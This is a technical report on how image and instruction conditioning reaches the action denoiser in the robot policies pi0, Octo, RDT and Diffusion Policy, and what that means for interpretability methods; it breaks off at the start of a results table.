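# How vision and language conditioning enters the action denoiser in pi0, Octo, RDT and Diffusion Policy

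## Robot policies that produce actions by denoising

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that maps what a robot senses to what it should do next. One family of policies uses a method from image generators. The policy starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes through a network until they form a usable movement. Camera images and, in most designs, a written instruction guide the refinement.

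Diffusion Policy, Octo, RDT and pi0 (also written π0) are well-documented policies of this kind, and each feeds images and instructions into the denoising network differently. The method determines which of the policy's internal quantities stay fixed while it denoises an action and which ones change. This matters for inspecting the policy, because many of the standard tools for inspecting neural networks were developed on models that process each input in a single pass.

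These policies take similar inputs. The pi0 model (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024) receives two or three colour images, an instruction and a vector of joint angles. Each call to the policy outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future robot actions. A pi0 chunk holds 50 actions. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, the controller executes 25 of the actions, which takes half a second, and then calls the policy again with new images.

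*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for predicting a chunk of actions instead of one at a time. When a robot can go round an obstacle on either side, a policy that picks each action separately may take one action from the left-hand route and the next from the right-hand route, making the arm jitter between them. Policies that predict single steps also tend to get stuck where the human demonstrator paused. However, executing a chunk makes the robot slower to react, since it ignores new images until it has finished the part it committed to. Chi and colleagues usually predicted 16 actions and executed 8, which worked best on most of the tasks they tried.

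The denoiser is the network that refines a noisy action chunk. It takes the chunk, an index for the current noise level, and the conditioning, which is the information from images, instruction and robot state that guides the refinement. Each call to the denoiser during sampling is one denoising step. Most of these designs also have a larger network, the backbone, that processes images and language before denoising starts.

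### The four models

Diffusion Policy (2023), the oldest of the four, learns one manipulation task at a time from human demonstrations, often around 200 of them. In the convolutional version, which Chi and colleagues recommend trying first, the denoiser has 256 million parameters for most simulated tasks and 67 million on real robots, and the image encoder adds about 22 million. A transformer version is smaller, at 9 to 80 million. The original Diffusion Policy takes images and robot state as input but no language, so the demonstrations alone determine the task. The conditioning scales and shifts the denoiser's internal features.

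Researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind built Octo as an open starting point that other laboratories could adapt to their own robots (Ghosh, Walke et al., 2024). They released versions with 27 and 93 million parameters, trained on 800,000 robot episodes from the pooled Open X-Embodiment collection. A user can specify the task with an instruction or a goal image. Octo's pretraining leaves out joint angles because policies that received them "seemed generally worse". A learned summary token carries the conditioning to a small denoiser.

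In *RDT-1B*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University built RDT (Robotics Diffusion Transformer) for two-armed robots, for which data is scarce. They pretrained the 1.2-billion-parameter model on 46 datasets from many kinds of robot, totaling more than a million trajectories, then fine-tuned it on over 6,000 episodes from their own two-armed robot. The denoiser takes in image and language features through attention.

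pi0 is the largest of the four, with 3.3 billion parameters. Physical Intelligence started from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added 300 million for an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that processes robot state and noisy actions. The action expert reads stored attention data from the vision-language part. Black and colleagues trained pi0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data plus open datasets, aiming at long, dexterous jobs such as folding laundry. Physical Intelligence later released the code and trained weights as openpi, and in September 2025 it added an upgraded version, pi0.5, to the same repository.

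### Why averaging fails

A robot can usually complete a task with more than one motion. In Push-T, a benchmark where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the arm can go around the block on the left or the right. A two-armed robot can pick up a cube from a table with its left hand, its right hand or both. Human demonstrators choose among these options with little consistency, so the training data contains all of them.

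Suppose an ordinary regression network learns from such data. It outputs one action and trains on squared error. For a given observation $o$, the output that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions,

$$\arg\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|A - f\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[A \mid o].$$

If half the demonstrations swing left around a block and half swing right, their mean goes straight into it. Liu and colleagues make this argument for RDT, noting that the average of several good actions can be completely infeasible.

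Two teams tested how much denoising helps by replacing the denoiser with regression and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues report that the small Octo model succeeded in 83% of trials with its diffusion head and 35% with a squared-error head, over 40 trials on four tasks. They describe the regression policies as "hedging" because the arm moved very slowly and at times failed to rotate the gripper. For RDT, the gap was widest when the instruction was to fill a cup one-third full. The diffusion model poured the right amount in all eight trials, and the regression model did so in one. When pouring water in an unfamiliar room, the diffusion model succeeded five times and the regression model four, so the RDT results are suggestive at best outside the first task.

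A good action head has to keep different options separate and still place the gripper accurately. Octo was also tested with a third head, which sorts each action dimension into 256 bins and can therefore represent several options at once. It did worse than regression, with a success rate of 18%. Those policies were decisive but imprecise, and often missed the grasp.

### The sampling loop

Diffusion Policy and Octo use the update rule of denoising diffusion probabilistic models, or DDPM. Write $A^k$ for the chunk with $k$ denoising steps still to go and $O$ for the conditioning. Sampling starts from $A^K$, which is pure Gaussian noise, and repeats

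$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

until it reaches $A^0$, the chunk that goes to the robot. The denoiser $\varepsilon_\theta$ outputs an estimate of the noise in the current chunk. The rule subtracts a portion $\gamma$ of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and rescales by $\alpha$. All three coefficients depend on $k$ through a schedule that the designers choose beforehand. In Octo the same formula holds with the embedding of the summary token in place of $O$.

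RDT's denoiser estimates the clean chunk directly, $\hat a^0 = f_\theta(\ell, o, a^k, k)$, where $\ell$ is the instruction. Each step then blends that estimate with the current noisy chunk and adds fresh noise,

$$a^{k-1} = c_k\,\hat a^0 + d_k\,a^k + \sigma^k z,$$

with weights $c_k$ and $d_k$ that again come from the schedule, and with no added noise on the last step. The difference from DDPM's noise estimate is mostly one of bookkeeping. Anyone who knows the noisy chunk and the noise level can compute the clean estimate from the noise estimate and back.

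Octo uses 20 denoising steps. Diffusion Policy uses 100 in simulation and fewer on real robots, where it uses DDIM, a sampler that skips most of the noise levels. The Diffusion Policy paper gives the real-robot number as 10 in its main text and 16 in its appendix. RDT uses a faster solver to cut its sampling steps from 100 to 5.

pi0 replaces the diffusion recipe with flow matching, which is simpler to write down. Let $A$ be a clean chunk, $\varepsilon$ a chunk of Gaussian noise, and $\tau$ a number between 0 and 1. The noisy chunk lies on the straight line between them:

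$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon.$$

At $\tau = 0$ it is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the clean chunk. Differentiating with respect to $\tau$ gives the velocity along the line, $A - \varepsilon$. The denoiser $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the noisy chunk, $\tau$ and the observation $o$, and sampling follows the prediction in small Euler steps,

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o),$$

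where $v_\theta$ also receives $\tau$, though the notation leaves it out. With $\delta = 0.1$ the trip from noise to action takes ten denoising steps.

Black and colleagues print the training target as $\varepsilon - A$, noise minus action, but this is inconsistent with their Euler rule, which starts from noise and adds each step. One full-length step from $\varepsilon$ along $A - \varepsilon$ lands on $A$, while the same step along the printed target lands on $2\varepsilon - A$, further from the action than where it began. The released code is consistent, according to the lines quoted in a set of Chinese-language reading notes, *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*. It also uses noise minus action, but its time variable runs from 1 at the noise to 0 at the clean action chunk in steps of −0.1, so the two minus signs cancel. From here on, this report uses action minus noise, with $\tau$ rising from 0 to 1.

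### One noise level per training example

Training involves no loop. To train Diffusion Policy, one takes a demonstrated chunk, draws a single step index $k$ at random, adds noise of the matching strength and scores the denoiser on how well it recovers that noise. pi0 works the same way with $\tau$ in the place of $k$ and the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\|^2.$$

pi0's designers draw $\tau$ from a distribution that favours noisier values because they hypothesized that the hard part is working out roughly which action the observation calls for. The code draws one value per example and applies it to all 50 actions in the chunk. Training therefore runs the denoiser once per example, at one noise level, and no training signal passes from one denoising step to the next. The denoiser runs in a loop only at sampling time, when each step after the first starts from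 a chunk that the denoiser partly produced.

The loss is squared error again, so the denoiser also averages, but only over the clean action chunks that could have produced the given noisy chunk at the given noise level. As the noise falls, that set shrinks to a single chunk.

A toy case shows how this plays out. Let the action be one number, and let the demonstrations contain $+1$ and $-1$ equally often for the same observation. A perfect denoiser at noisy value $x$ then has as its best guess of the clean action

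$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid x, \tau] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau x}{(1-\tau)^2}\right),$$

and its velocity is that guess minus $x$, divided by $1-\tau$. Start at $x = 1$ and take ten Euler steps. On the first step the guess is 0, exactly the useless average that regression would return, and $x$ moves towards it. By the fourth step the guess has risen to 0.43, by the sixth to 0.88 and by the seventh to 0.99. Meanwhile $x$ sinks to about 0.69 at the half-way point, turns round and finishes at 1. A start at $-1$ mirrors all this and finishes at $-1$. The observation never changed; the starting noise decided which action came out. Real denoisers are imperfect and work in hundreds of dimensions, but Chi and colleagues saw the same pattern on Push-T, where their policy approached the block about equally often from either side and stuck to one side within each attempt.

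### Attention and the residual stream

Octo, RDT and pi0 are transformers, which process sequences of tokens. Each token is a vector of numbers that can represent a piece of a word, a patch of an image or one robot action. An operation called attention moves information between tokens.

In each attention layer, learned matrices turn the vector of token $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of the others and uses the results to weight their values:

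$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + m_{ij}\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d} + m_{il}\right)}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $m_{ij}$ is the mask, which equals 0 where token $i$ may attend to token $j$ and $-\infty$ where it may not. A mask value of $-\infty$ makes the weight $w_{ij}$ exactly zero. A mask can therefore let action tokens attend to image tokens while preventing image tokens from attending to action tokens. In cross-attention, which RDT uses for conditioning, the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another.

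Each attention layer adds its output to a token's vector, and so does the small feed-forward network that follows. The vector at a token position is therefore a running sum of the layers' contributions so far, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. The convolutional Diffusion Policy has no tokens or attention of this kind, and its activations are indexed by channel and by position in time along the action chunk.

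### Tools built for a single pass

Five methods from the study of language and vision models matter for what follows.

- A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some property, say the colour of the object to grasp, from a network's activations. It assumes that the property, if present, lies along a direction that a linear map can find, and a successful probe does not establish that the network itself uses the property.
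- A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary, in the hope that single directions match recognisable concepts. It assumes that activations really are sparse sums and that one dictionary suits all the activations it trains on.
- The logit lens applies a language model's final output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. It assumes that the earlier layer already represents things in the coordinates that the output layer expects.
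- Activation patching runs a network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and measures how the output changes. It assumes that the two places correspond and that the patched network still behaves roughly as it normally would.
- Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations during a run to push the output in some direction. It assumes that the vector has much the same effect wherever the researcher adds it.

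In their usual form, all five also assume that an input produces one activation per layer and token position. This is true of pi0's image and instruction tokens, but each of its action tokens has ten activations per layer for a single observation, one from each denoising step.

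## What it means for a component to run once per action

In the usual shorthand, pi0's vision-language part runs once per action, meaning once per action chunk, while the action expert runs at every denoising step.

The shorthand comes from work on inference speed. Black and colleagues timed pi0 on a consumer graphics card with three cameras. Encoding the images took 14 ms, the pass over the observation took 32 ms, and all ten denoising steps took 27 ms. If pi0 repeated the image encoding and observation pass at every denoising step, the total would rise from 73 ms to about 490 ms, nearly the full half second between calls on a robot that runs at 50 commands per second. Even when this work is done only once, the denoising loop can take most of the time. *MambaAct* (2026), which proposes an action expert that needs less compute, reports that ten denoising steps account for 70.1% of the latency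 in pi0.5 and 86.4% in SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy with a much smaller backbone.

Someone who wants to interpret the network also needs to know whether a component's output changes from one run to the next, because a component can run ten times and produce the same numbers each time.

### A test for step-independence

Write the denoiser as

$$v(A, k, c), \qquad c = h(o),$$

where $o$ is the observation, $A$ the noisy chunk and $k$ the denoising step (in pi0, $k$ fixes the noise level $\tau$). The function $h$ covers everything the policy computes from the observation before denoising starts. Its output $c$ is the conditioning interface, the exact set of numbers through which the observation encoders influence the denoiser. Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, a method for steering robot policies, write flow-matching policies in the same form.

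Since neither $A$ nor $k$ enters $h$, everything in $c$ has the same value at every denoising step. The denoiser can contain values like that too, and finding them takes a test. Pick any activation $z$ in the policy, hold $o$ fixed, change $A$ or $k$, and see whether $z$ changes. The activation is step-independent if

$$z(o, A, k) = z(o, A', k')$$

for every choice of noisy chunks and steps, and step-dependent otherwise. During sampling $A$ and $k$ change together, but a researcher can change them one at a time. Diffusion Policy's FiLM parameters, the scales and shifts that carry its conditioning, change with $k$ but not with $A$.

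An activation that passes the test is also the same for every starting noise. In Push-T, Diffusion Policy can go around either side of the block from the same observation, and its image features are identical whichever side it takes. A probe on those features can at best estimate the probability of each side, and can't predict which one the current sample will take.

Running the test on a few noisy chunks can show that an activation is step-dependent, but it can't prove the opposite, because an untested chunk might change the activation. Proving independence requires checking that no path in the architecture leads from $A$ or $k$ to $z$. The numerical test is still useful for checking that the code matches the diagram, up to rounding error.

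### Counting runs and counting values

"Runs once" can mean four different things. In a 20-second episode, a robot that calls pi0 every half second, with ten denoising steps per call, generates 40 chunks and runs 400 denoising steps.

| When the policy computes a value | Computations per episode | Different values, at most | Step-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per episode | 1 | 1 | Yes |
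| Once per chunk | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| At every step, with the same result | 400 | 40 | Yes |
| At every step, with a different result | 400 | 400 | No |

The number of computations determines the cost. The number of different values determines how many activations a researcher has to explain.

An instruction usually stays the same for a whole episode, so an encoder that sees only the instruction could run once at the start. Octo's pretrained language encoder could do this, because it processes the text before it is combined with image tokens. An encoder in which instruction tokens attend to image tokens has to run again whenever the image changes. In pi0.5, for example, a new camera frame can change the instruction tokens' keys and values in every layer after the first. According to *Pi0.5*, SGLang's guide to serving the model, this is why the software can't reuse the instruction's part of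 the cache when only the image has changed.

*CrossVLA* (2026) tested reusing pi0.5's cached keys and values from earlier control steps whenever the new images looked similar enough, while the action expert ran as normal. With a loose similarity threshold, the policy reused the cache 86% of the time and failed its only trial. With a stricter threshold and at most five reuses in a row, it reused the cache 64% of the time and failed both trials. It succeeded in the one trial without reuse. Four trials are very little evidence, but the failures are what one would expect if the cache is only good for the observation that produced it.

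Policies commonly compute image features once per action chunk. Diffusion Policy extracts them once, regardless of the number of denoising steps, and Octo runs its backbone once per action prediction. *ScaleVLA* (2026), a much larger policy, also reuses the same backbone features across all four of its denoising steps.

Some components run at every denoising step but produce the same result each time, which is easy to miss. In a third-party copy of the openpi code on Hugging Face, the sampling loop rebuilds pi0's state token at every step from the same joint angles. RDT also recomputes projections of its image and language features. A researcher who records one of these values at all ten steps has ten copies of one measurement, and counting them as ten data points would overstate the evidence.

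Notation can obscure which activations stay the same across denoising steps. Khayatan and colleagues label backbone activations by layer and token position, and add the denoising step as a third label for activations in the action expert. The step label is correct for the action tokens, whose activations change at each step. But pi0's state token also passes through the action expert, so it would get a step label even though its activations are the same at every step.

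A step-dependent component can also be mistaken for a fixed one, because a program can skip its computation and accept some error. *C³ache* (2026) speeds up policies that predict video alongside actions. It relies on the finding that what the action expert computes at a given denoising step is similar from one chunk to the next, so stored results can replace new ones. SGLang leaves similar approximate caching out of its default setup for pi0.5 because someone would first have to check how it affects the robot's behaviour. A log of which components ran would make a skipped component look fixed, but the test above would still classify it as step-dependent, since running it in full on a different noisy chunk gives a different output.

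### How an attention mask decides the case

In Octo and Diffusion Policy, the noisy action chunk never enters the image encoder, so no mask is needed to keep the encoder's activations the same across denoising steps. pi0 passes conditioning tokens and noisy action tokens through the same attention layers, so the attention mask determines which activations are step-independent. According to *Shallow-π* (Jeon, Choi and Kim, 2026), pi0-type policies can cache activations because the vision-language tokens can't attend to the action tokens.

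Two tokens are enough to see how it works. Let a condition token have the value 1 and an action token the value $a$. An attention layer gives equal weight to every token it is allowed to read and outputs the average. (This leaves out the step where the layer adds its output to the old value.)

- With the mask on, the condition token reads only itself. Its output is 1, whatever $a$ is.
- With the mask off, it reads both tokens, and its output is $(1 + a)/2$. That is 2 when $a = 3$ and 1 when $a = 1$.

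The action token attends to both tokens with or without the mask, so the conditioning still reaches it. In the example, one trial at $a = 1$ isn't enough to distinguish the masked and unmasked layers, because both give the same output. Distinguishing them requires a second value of $a$.

If a group of tokens starts from the observation alone and its tokens attend only to each other, their values depend only on the observation after the first layer, and therefore after every later layer. Even an indirect connection to the action tokens would break this. If image tokens could attend to the state token and the state token could attend to the action tokens, the state token would depend on the noisy actions after one layer and the image tokens would after two. pi0's mask blocks both connections.

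A mask only controls attention, though, and the step index can affect a token by other routes. In pi0, the step index enters through the input embeddings of the action tokens, so a mask that blocks attention to those tokens also blocks the step index. In pi0.5, the step index also adjusts the normalisation in every layer of the action expert, as SGLang describes. Any token that passed through those layers would change from step to step, even if it could not attend to any action token. pi0.5 avoids this for the robot state by converting it into tokens that the vision-language part processes with the instruction.

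### A fixed value can have a changing effect

Step-independence is a property of a value, and says nothing about what the denoiser does with it. *VLAFlow* (2026), a training framework for robot policies with a pi0-style cache, writes out the attention that takes place in the action expert. In simplified notation,

$$\text{out} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[K_c;\,K_A]^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)[V_c;\,V_A].$$

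The keys $K_c$ and values $V_c$ come from the cache and stay fixed for the whole chunk. The queries $Q$, keys $K_A$ and values $V_A$ come from the action tokens and change at each step. The weight on a cached value depends on the current query and on $K_A$, so it also changes at each step.

Suppose the cache holds two tokens with keys $1$ and $-1$ and values 10 and 0, and we ignore the action tokens' own keys. An action token receives about 1.2 from the cache if its query is $-1$, 5 from the same cache if its query is 0, and about 8.8 if its query is 1.

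The same thing happens to the output of the whole denoiser. In the one-number policy, the demonstrations for observation $o$ contain $+1$ and $-1$ equally often. For a second observation $o'$, every demonstration is $+1$, so a perfect denoiser always guesses $+1$. We can run the sampler on $o$ and, at one chosen step, measure how much the guess would change if $c' = h(o')$ replaced $c = h(o)$.

| Denoising step | Change in the guess, starting noise $+1$ | Change in the guess, starting noise $-1$ |
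|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4th | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| 6th | 0.12 | 1.88 |
| 7th | 0.01 | 1.99 |

Both $c$ and $c'$ are constant throughout. Late in a run, swapping one for the other has almost no effect if the run was already heading for $+1$, but nearly its largest possible effect if the run was heading for $-1$. An experimenter who tried the swap only at the seventh step with the first starting noise would conclude that the conditioning hardly mattered.

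There is some evidence that a real policy's layers also behave differently at different noise levels. Jeon and colleagues measured how similar the features of neighbouring layers are in pi0.5 and found that the pattern varied substantially with $\tau$. In most early and late layers, similarity was lower at the noisy end than at the clean end, but there were exceptions, for instance between layers 13 and 14. These measurements don't isolate the effect of the images or the instruction. Similarity is also a poor guide to importance. Layers 1 and 2 were more alike than layers 16 and 17, yet skipping in the early pair lowered the robot's success rate much more. Finding out what a fixed value does requires changing it at individual steps and measuring the result.

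### Why training hides the distinction

The sampling code in the Hugging Face copy of openpi separates the two kinds of component. It first passes the image and instruction tokens through the model to fill the cache, then runs a loop that processes only the state and action tokens. The training function in the same file needs neither the loop nor the cache because each example has only one noise level, so all the tokens go through the model in one call. Each image token and each action token therefore gets exactly one activation per layer during training.

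The mask is the same in both functions, so the image tokens' activations are also independent of the noise during training. A single training pass can't show this because it uses only one noise level. The same demonstration may come up again with a different $\tau$, but by then the weights have changed. Diffusion Policy trains the image encoder and the denoiser together, so the encoder has to learn features that work at every noise level, even though each training example tests them at only one.

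Running the training code over a dataset is the convenient way to collect activations, and the result has the shape that single-pass tools take as input. Each image-token vector is the one the policy would use throughout sampling, but each action-token vector belongs to one randomly drawn noise level $\tau$. A probe trained on the action-token vectors would learn from a mixture of noise levels unless the researcher had recorded $\tau$ with each vector.

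ScaleVLA is an exception because its training updates only the action head. The backbone features for a given observation therefore stay the same across training passes and noise levels, so ScaleVLA computes them once in advance and reuses them.

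## Feature scaling and shifting in Diffusion Policy

The convolutional version of Diffusion Policy conditions its denoiser through FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. FiLM takes the value $u_j$ of feature channel $j$ and replaces it with

$$u'_j = \gamma_j\,u_j + \beta_j,$$

where a small network computes the scale $\gamma_j$ and the shift $\beta_j$ from the conditioning. A scale near zero silences the channel, a negative scale flips its sign, and a shift moves its value up or down whatever the noisy actions contain. Image pixels and image tokens never enter the denoiser. Everything it receives from the cameras arrives as scales and shifts.

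### From camera images to one vector

Each camera has its own ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, which Chi and colleagues train from scratch together with the denoiser. They replace its batch normalisation with group normalisation, because batch normalisation is unstable when combined with the running average of weights that diffusion models usually keep. They also replace the final average pooling with a spatial softmax, which preserves information about where things are.

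A spatial softmax turns each of the network's last feature maps into a set of weights over image positions and outputs the weighted average position. This pair of coordinates indicates where in the image the feature was active but gives little information about how strongly. If a map responds equally to two identical cups, the coordinates are halfway between them.

LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for robot learning, implements Diffusion Policy. Its default configuration, in a commit titled *backup wip*, keeps 32 maps per image, so each image becomes 64 coordinates. The policy encodes the current and previous images separately, then joins their features and the robot's state at both time steps into one vector. Push-T has one camera and a two-number robot state, so its vector has 2 × (64 + 2) = 132 numbers. This vector is the conditioning $c$ from the previous section.

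Diffusion Policy's code crops each image at random during training but always takes the centre crop at inference. A researcher who collects features with the training code will therefore get different values for the same observation on every pass, and the denoising steps do not cause this variation.

The features are also specific to the policy. On Square, a simulated manipulation task, Chi and colleagues measured 94% success with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and 58% with one pretrained on ImageNet and frozen. Fine-tuning the pretrained network raised success to 92%. A larger image transformer, pretrained with CLIP, went from 70% frozen to 98% fine-tuned. Each figure comes from 50 starting positions, so the small differences mean little, but freezing lowers success substantially. Findings about the features of image classifiers may not carry over to an encoder trained for control.

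### Why the images stay outside the loop

An earlier diffusion planner by Janner and colleagues modelled observations and actions jointly, so its denoiser had to generate future observations as well as actions. Diffusion Policy models only the distribution of actions given the observation, $p(A \mid O)$. According to Chi and colleagues, this makes sampling faster and the actions more accurate, and makes it feasible to train the image encoder along with the denoiser. Diffusion Policy can encode its images once per chunk, whereas the future observations in a joint model would be part of the noisy sample and change at every denoising step.

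With 10 DDIM steps, a call to the policy takes 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3080. In the real-world Push-T task, the policy issues 10 commands a second and executes six actions from each chunk, so each call covers 0.6 seconds of movement.

Chi and colleagues also tried inpainting, in which the sampler writes the known observation into the noisy array and the denoiser fills in the rest. FiLM did better on every task except Push-T. Their published score for the convolutional policy on Push-T without images therefore comes from an inpainting model. In that model the FiLM layers would receive only the step index, so their scales and shifts would contain no information about the observation.

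### Inside a residual block

The denoiser is a one-dimensional U-Net that applies convolutions to the action chunk along the time axis. The downward half shortens a 16-action chunk to 8 and then 4 time positions while increasing the number of feature channels, and the upward half restores the original length. Shortcut connections carry features from the downward half to the upward half.

The LeRobot commit *Integrate diffusion policy* contains a full copy of this network. It has 12 residual blocks, with six on the way down, two in the middle and four on the way up. Each block does the following:

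1. A convolution, a group normalisation and a nonlinearity called Mish turn the block's input into features $u$.
2. The block joins the step embedding $e(k)$ and the observation vector $c$, applies Mish to every entry, and passes the result through its own linear layer to get $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
3. FiLM replaces $u$ with $\gamma u + \beta$.
4. A second convolution, normalisation and Mish process the modulated features, and the block adds its original input to the result.

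All 12 blocks receive the same $e(k)$ and $c$, but each has its own linear layer, so the observation can have a different effect at each depth.

Within a block, FiLM applies the same scale and shift at every time position, so it can amplify a feature throughout the chunk but can't change the third action without also changing the tenth. Differences between positions must come from the noisy chunk and the convolutions.

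The code also has an optional second route, called local conditioning, which feeds in a separate observation vector for each time position. LeRobot's image policy doesn't use it. Enabling it would remove the separation described above, because the local encoder is built from FiLM blocks that receive the step embedding. Its output would change at every denoising step even though the observation had not.

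### Splitting the scale and shift

The FiLM parameters change with $k$, but the part of them that comes from the observation doesn't. Mish acts on each number separately,

$$\mathrm{Mish}(z) = z\,\tanh\!\left(\ln(1+e^z)\right),$$

so applying it to the joined vector is the same as applying it to the two halves and joining the results. The linear layer's weight matrix $W$ then splits by columns into a part $W_e$ that multiplies the step embedding and a part $W_c$ that multiplies the observation:

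$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma\\ \beta\end{bmatrix}
= W\,\mathrm{Mish}\!\begin{bmatrix}e(k)\\ c\end{bmatrix} + b
= \underbrace{W_e\,\mathrm{Mish}(e(k)) + b}_{\text{step term}}
+ \underbrace{W_c\,\mathrm{Mish}(c)}_{\text{observation term}}.$$

The observation term doesn't depend on $k$ or the noisy actions, so it is the same at every denoising step. The policy still recomputes it each time and never stores it separately. A researcher who records $\gamma$ and $\beta$ therefore sees only the sum of this term and the step-dependent term, which changes from step to step.

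Since $\mathrm{Mish}(0) = 0$, replacing $c$ with zeros gives the step term alone, and subtracting that from the full output leaves the observation term. The step term depends only on $k$, so a model trained with 100 noise levels has 100 step terms per block, which are the same for every observation. Adding each block's single observation term to its step terms gives every scale and shift in a sampling run.

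The bias $b$ could go with either term, so the absolute size of the observation term has no particular meaning. Differences between observations do. Replacing $c$ with $c'$ changes the scales and shifts by

$$W_c\left(\mathrm{Mish}(c') - \mathrm{Mish}(c)\right)$$

at every denoising step. In LeRobot's default configuration the 12 blocks have 28,672 scales and shifts between them, but for a given $k$ they can vary only along the 132 directions that the Push-T observation vector supplies. They are a large and redundant copy of a small input.

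All of this depends on the order of operations in the code, which differs between public copies. LeRobot's version applies Mish before the linear layer. In *Source code for symm_learning.models.diffusion.cond_unet1d*, a page from another library, the linear layer comes first, although the header attributes the code to the Diffusion Policy repository. LeRobot's order is more likely to be the original, because a docstring in *backup wip* describes the policy file as code from the original project, while the other library has altered several other parts of the network.

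If Mish is applied after the scale and shift, its output no longer splits into a sum of separate contributions from the observation and the denoising step. Suppose the observation adds 1 to a channel's input to Mish. If the step adds 0, the observation raises the output from 0 to 0.87. If the step adds −1, the observation raises the output from −0.30 to 0, an increase of only 0.30. The two contributions still add up before Mish, so a researcher could record them there. The code for a checkpoint's residual block shows which order it uses.

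### Why the features still change

As with pi0's cached values, the observation term is fixed but its effect changes. In Diffusion Policy, this happens because the scale multiplies features computed from the noisy action chunk. The table shows invented numbers for one channel at an early denoising step, with 80 steps left, and at a late one, with 10 left.

| | 80 steps to go | 10 steps to go |
|---|---|---|
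| Feature before FiLM | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Step term (scale, shift) | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Observation term (scale, shift) | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Total (scale, shift) | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.2 |
| Feature after FiLM | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Part due to the observation term | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The observation term is the same in both columns, but removing it would lower the modulated feature by 2.0 at the early step and by 0.5 at the late one. This difference comes only from the feature's value before FiLM, not from the change in the step term. With the early scale and shift at both steps, the late feature would be −0.5 instead of 0.4, but removing the observation term would still lower it by 0.5.

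In the first block, the feature depends only on the noisy actions before it is scaled and shifted. Later blocks receive features that earlier blocks have already scaled and shifted, so their input also depends on the step and the observation. In all 12 blocks, the additive split applies to the scales and shifts but not to the features.

### When the code predicts only a shift

In both LeRobot versions, the residual block predicts only a shift unless a setting turns scaling on. The configuration in *backup wip* turns it on, so building the block directly can produce a different network from the one in the full policy.

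With a shift alone, FiLM reduces to

$$u' = u + \beta_{\text{step}}(k) + \beta_{\text{obs}}(c).$$

In the example above, the observation would then add 1.0 to the feature at both steps. Changing the observation in a single block, with everything else held fixed, shifts the modulated features by the same vector at every step and for every noisy chunk. This resembles steering with a vector that comes from the observation.

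This constancy ends at the next layer because, after another convolution, group normalisation divides the features by their standard deviation, which depends on the noisy actions. If the standard deviation were 2.0 at one step and 0.5 at another, a difference of 1.0 entering the normalisation would come out as 0.5 at the first step and 2.0 at the second.

### The transformer version

Diffusion Policy includes a second denoiser because convolutions tend to smooth out action sequences that change sharply. In this denoiser, each noisy action is a token. Each token attends to itself and to earlier action tokens, and it receives the observation through cross-attention in every layer instead of through FiLM.

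Which variant performs better depends on the task and the type of input. On Tool Hang, a simulated task that demands high precision, the transformer averaged 87% and the convolutional model 30% when both received exact object positions. With camera images, the transformer averaged 47% and the convolutional model 73%. In 20 trials of real-world Push-T, the convolutional model succeeded 95% of the time and the transformer 65%. The two networks differ in far more than their conditioning, so these results don't show whether FiLM or cross-attention is the better conditioning method.

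The paper and the available code differ on how the step index enters. The paper describes the step embedding as the first token in the sequence of noisy actions, but an annotated configuration for Chi and colleagues' transformer enables a setting that treats the step as conditioning. *Source code for symm_learning.models.diffusion.cond_transformer_regressor*, which documents a closely similar network, shows that this makes the step embedding the first token in the conditioning sequence, followed by the observation tokens.

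What happens to that sequence before cross-attention determines whether the observation tokens stay fixed. The code offers two options:

- With no conditioning layers, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. The step token changes at every step and the observation tokens don't.
- With one or more conditioning layers, a transformer encoder lets all the conditioning tokens attend to each other. The observation tokens can then read the step token, so they change at every step too.

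The annotated configuration uses no conditioning layers, which is also the default in CleanDiffuser, a library of diffusion models for decision-making. Here the observation tokens do not depend on the denoising step, though the code recomputes them at every step. A single configuration change would make them step-dependent without affecting the image encoder, so knowing that a policy encodes its images once is not enough to tell whether the tokens its denoiser receives depend on the step.

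In the documented network, the attention mask lets the action at position $i$ attend to the step token but only the first $i$ observation tokens. With two observations, the first action position can therefore attend to the older image but not the current one. This does no harm under LeRobot's timing convention, in which the chunk begins at the time of the older observation and the robot executes actions from the second position onward. But patching the newer observation would show no direct effect on the first action token, purely because of the mask.

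### How much FiLM contributes

*Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (Yuan, 2024) tests what FiLM contributes by comparing it with feeding the observation into the denoiser as ordinary input. The eight simulated tasks come from ManiSkill, a robot manipulation benchmark, and Adroit, a benchmark with a 24-joint robot hand. All eight use low-dimensional state observations instead of camera images.

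| Task | FiLM | Direct input |
|---|---|---|
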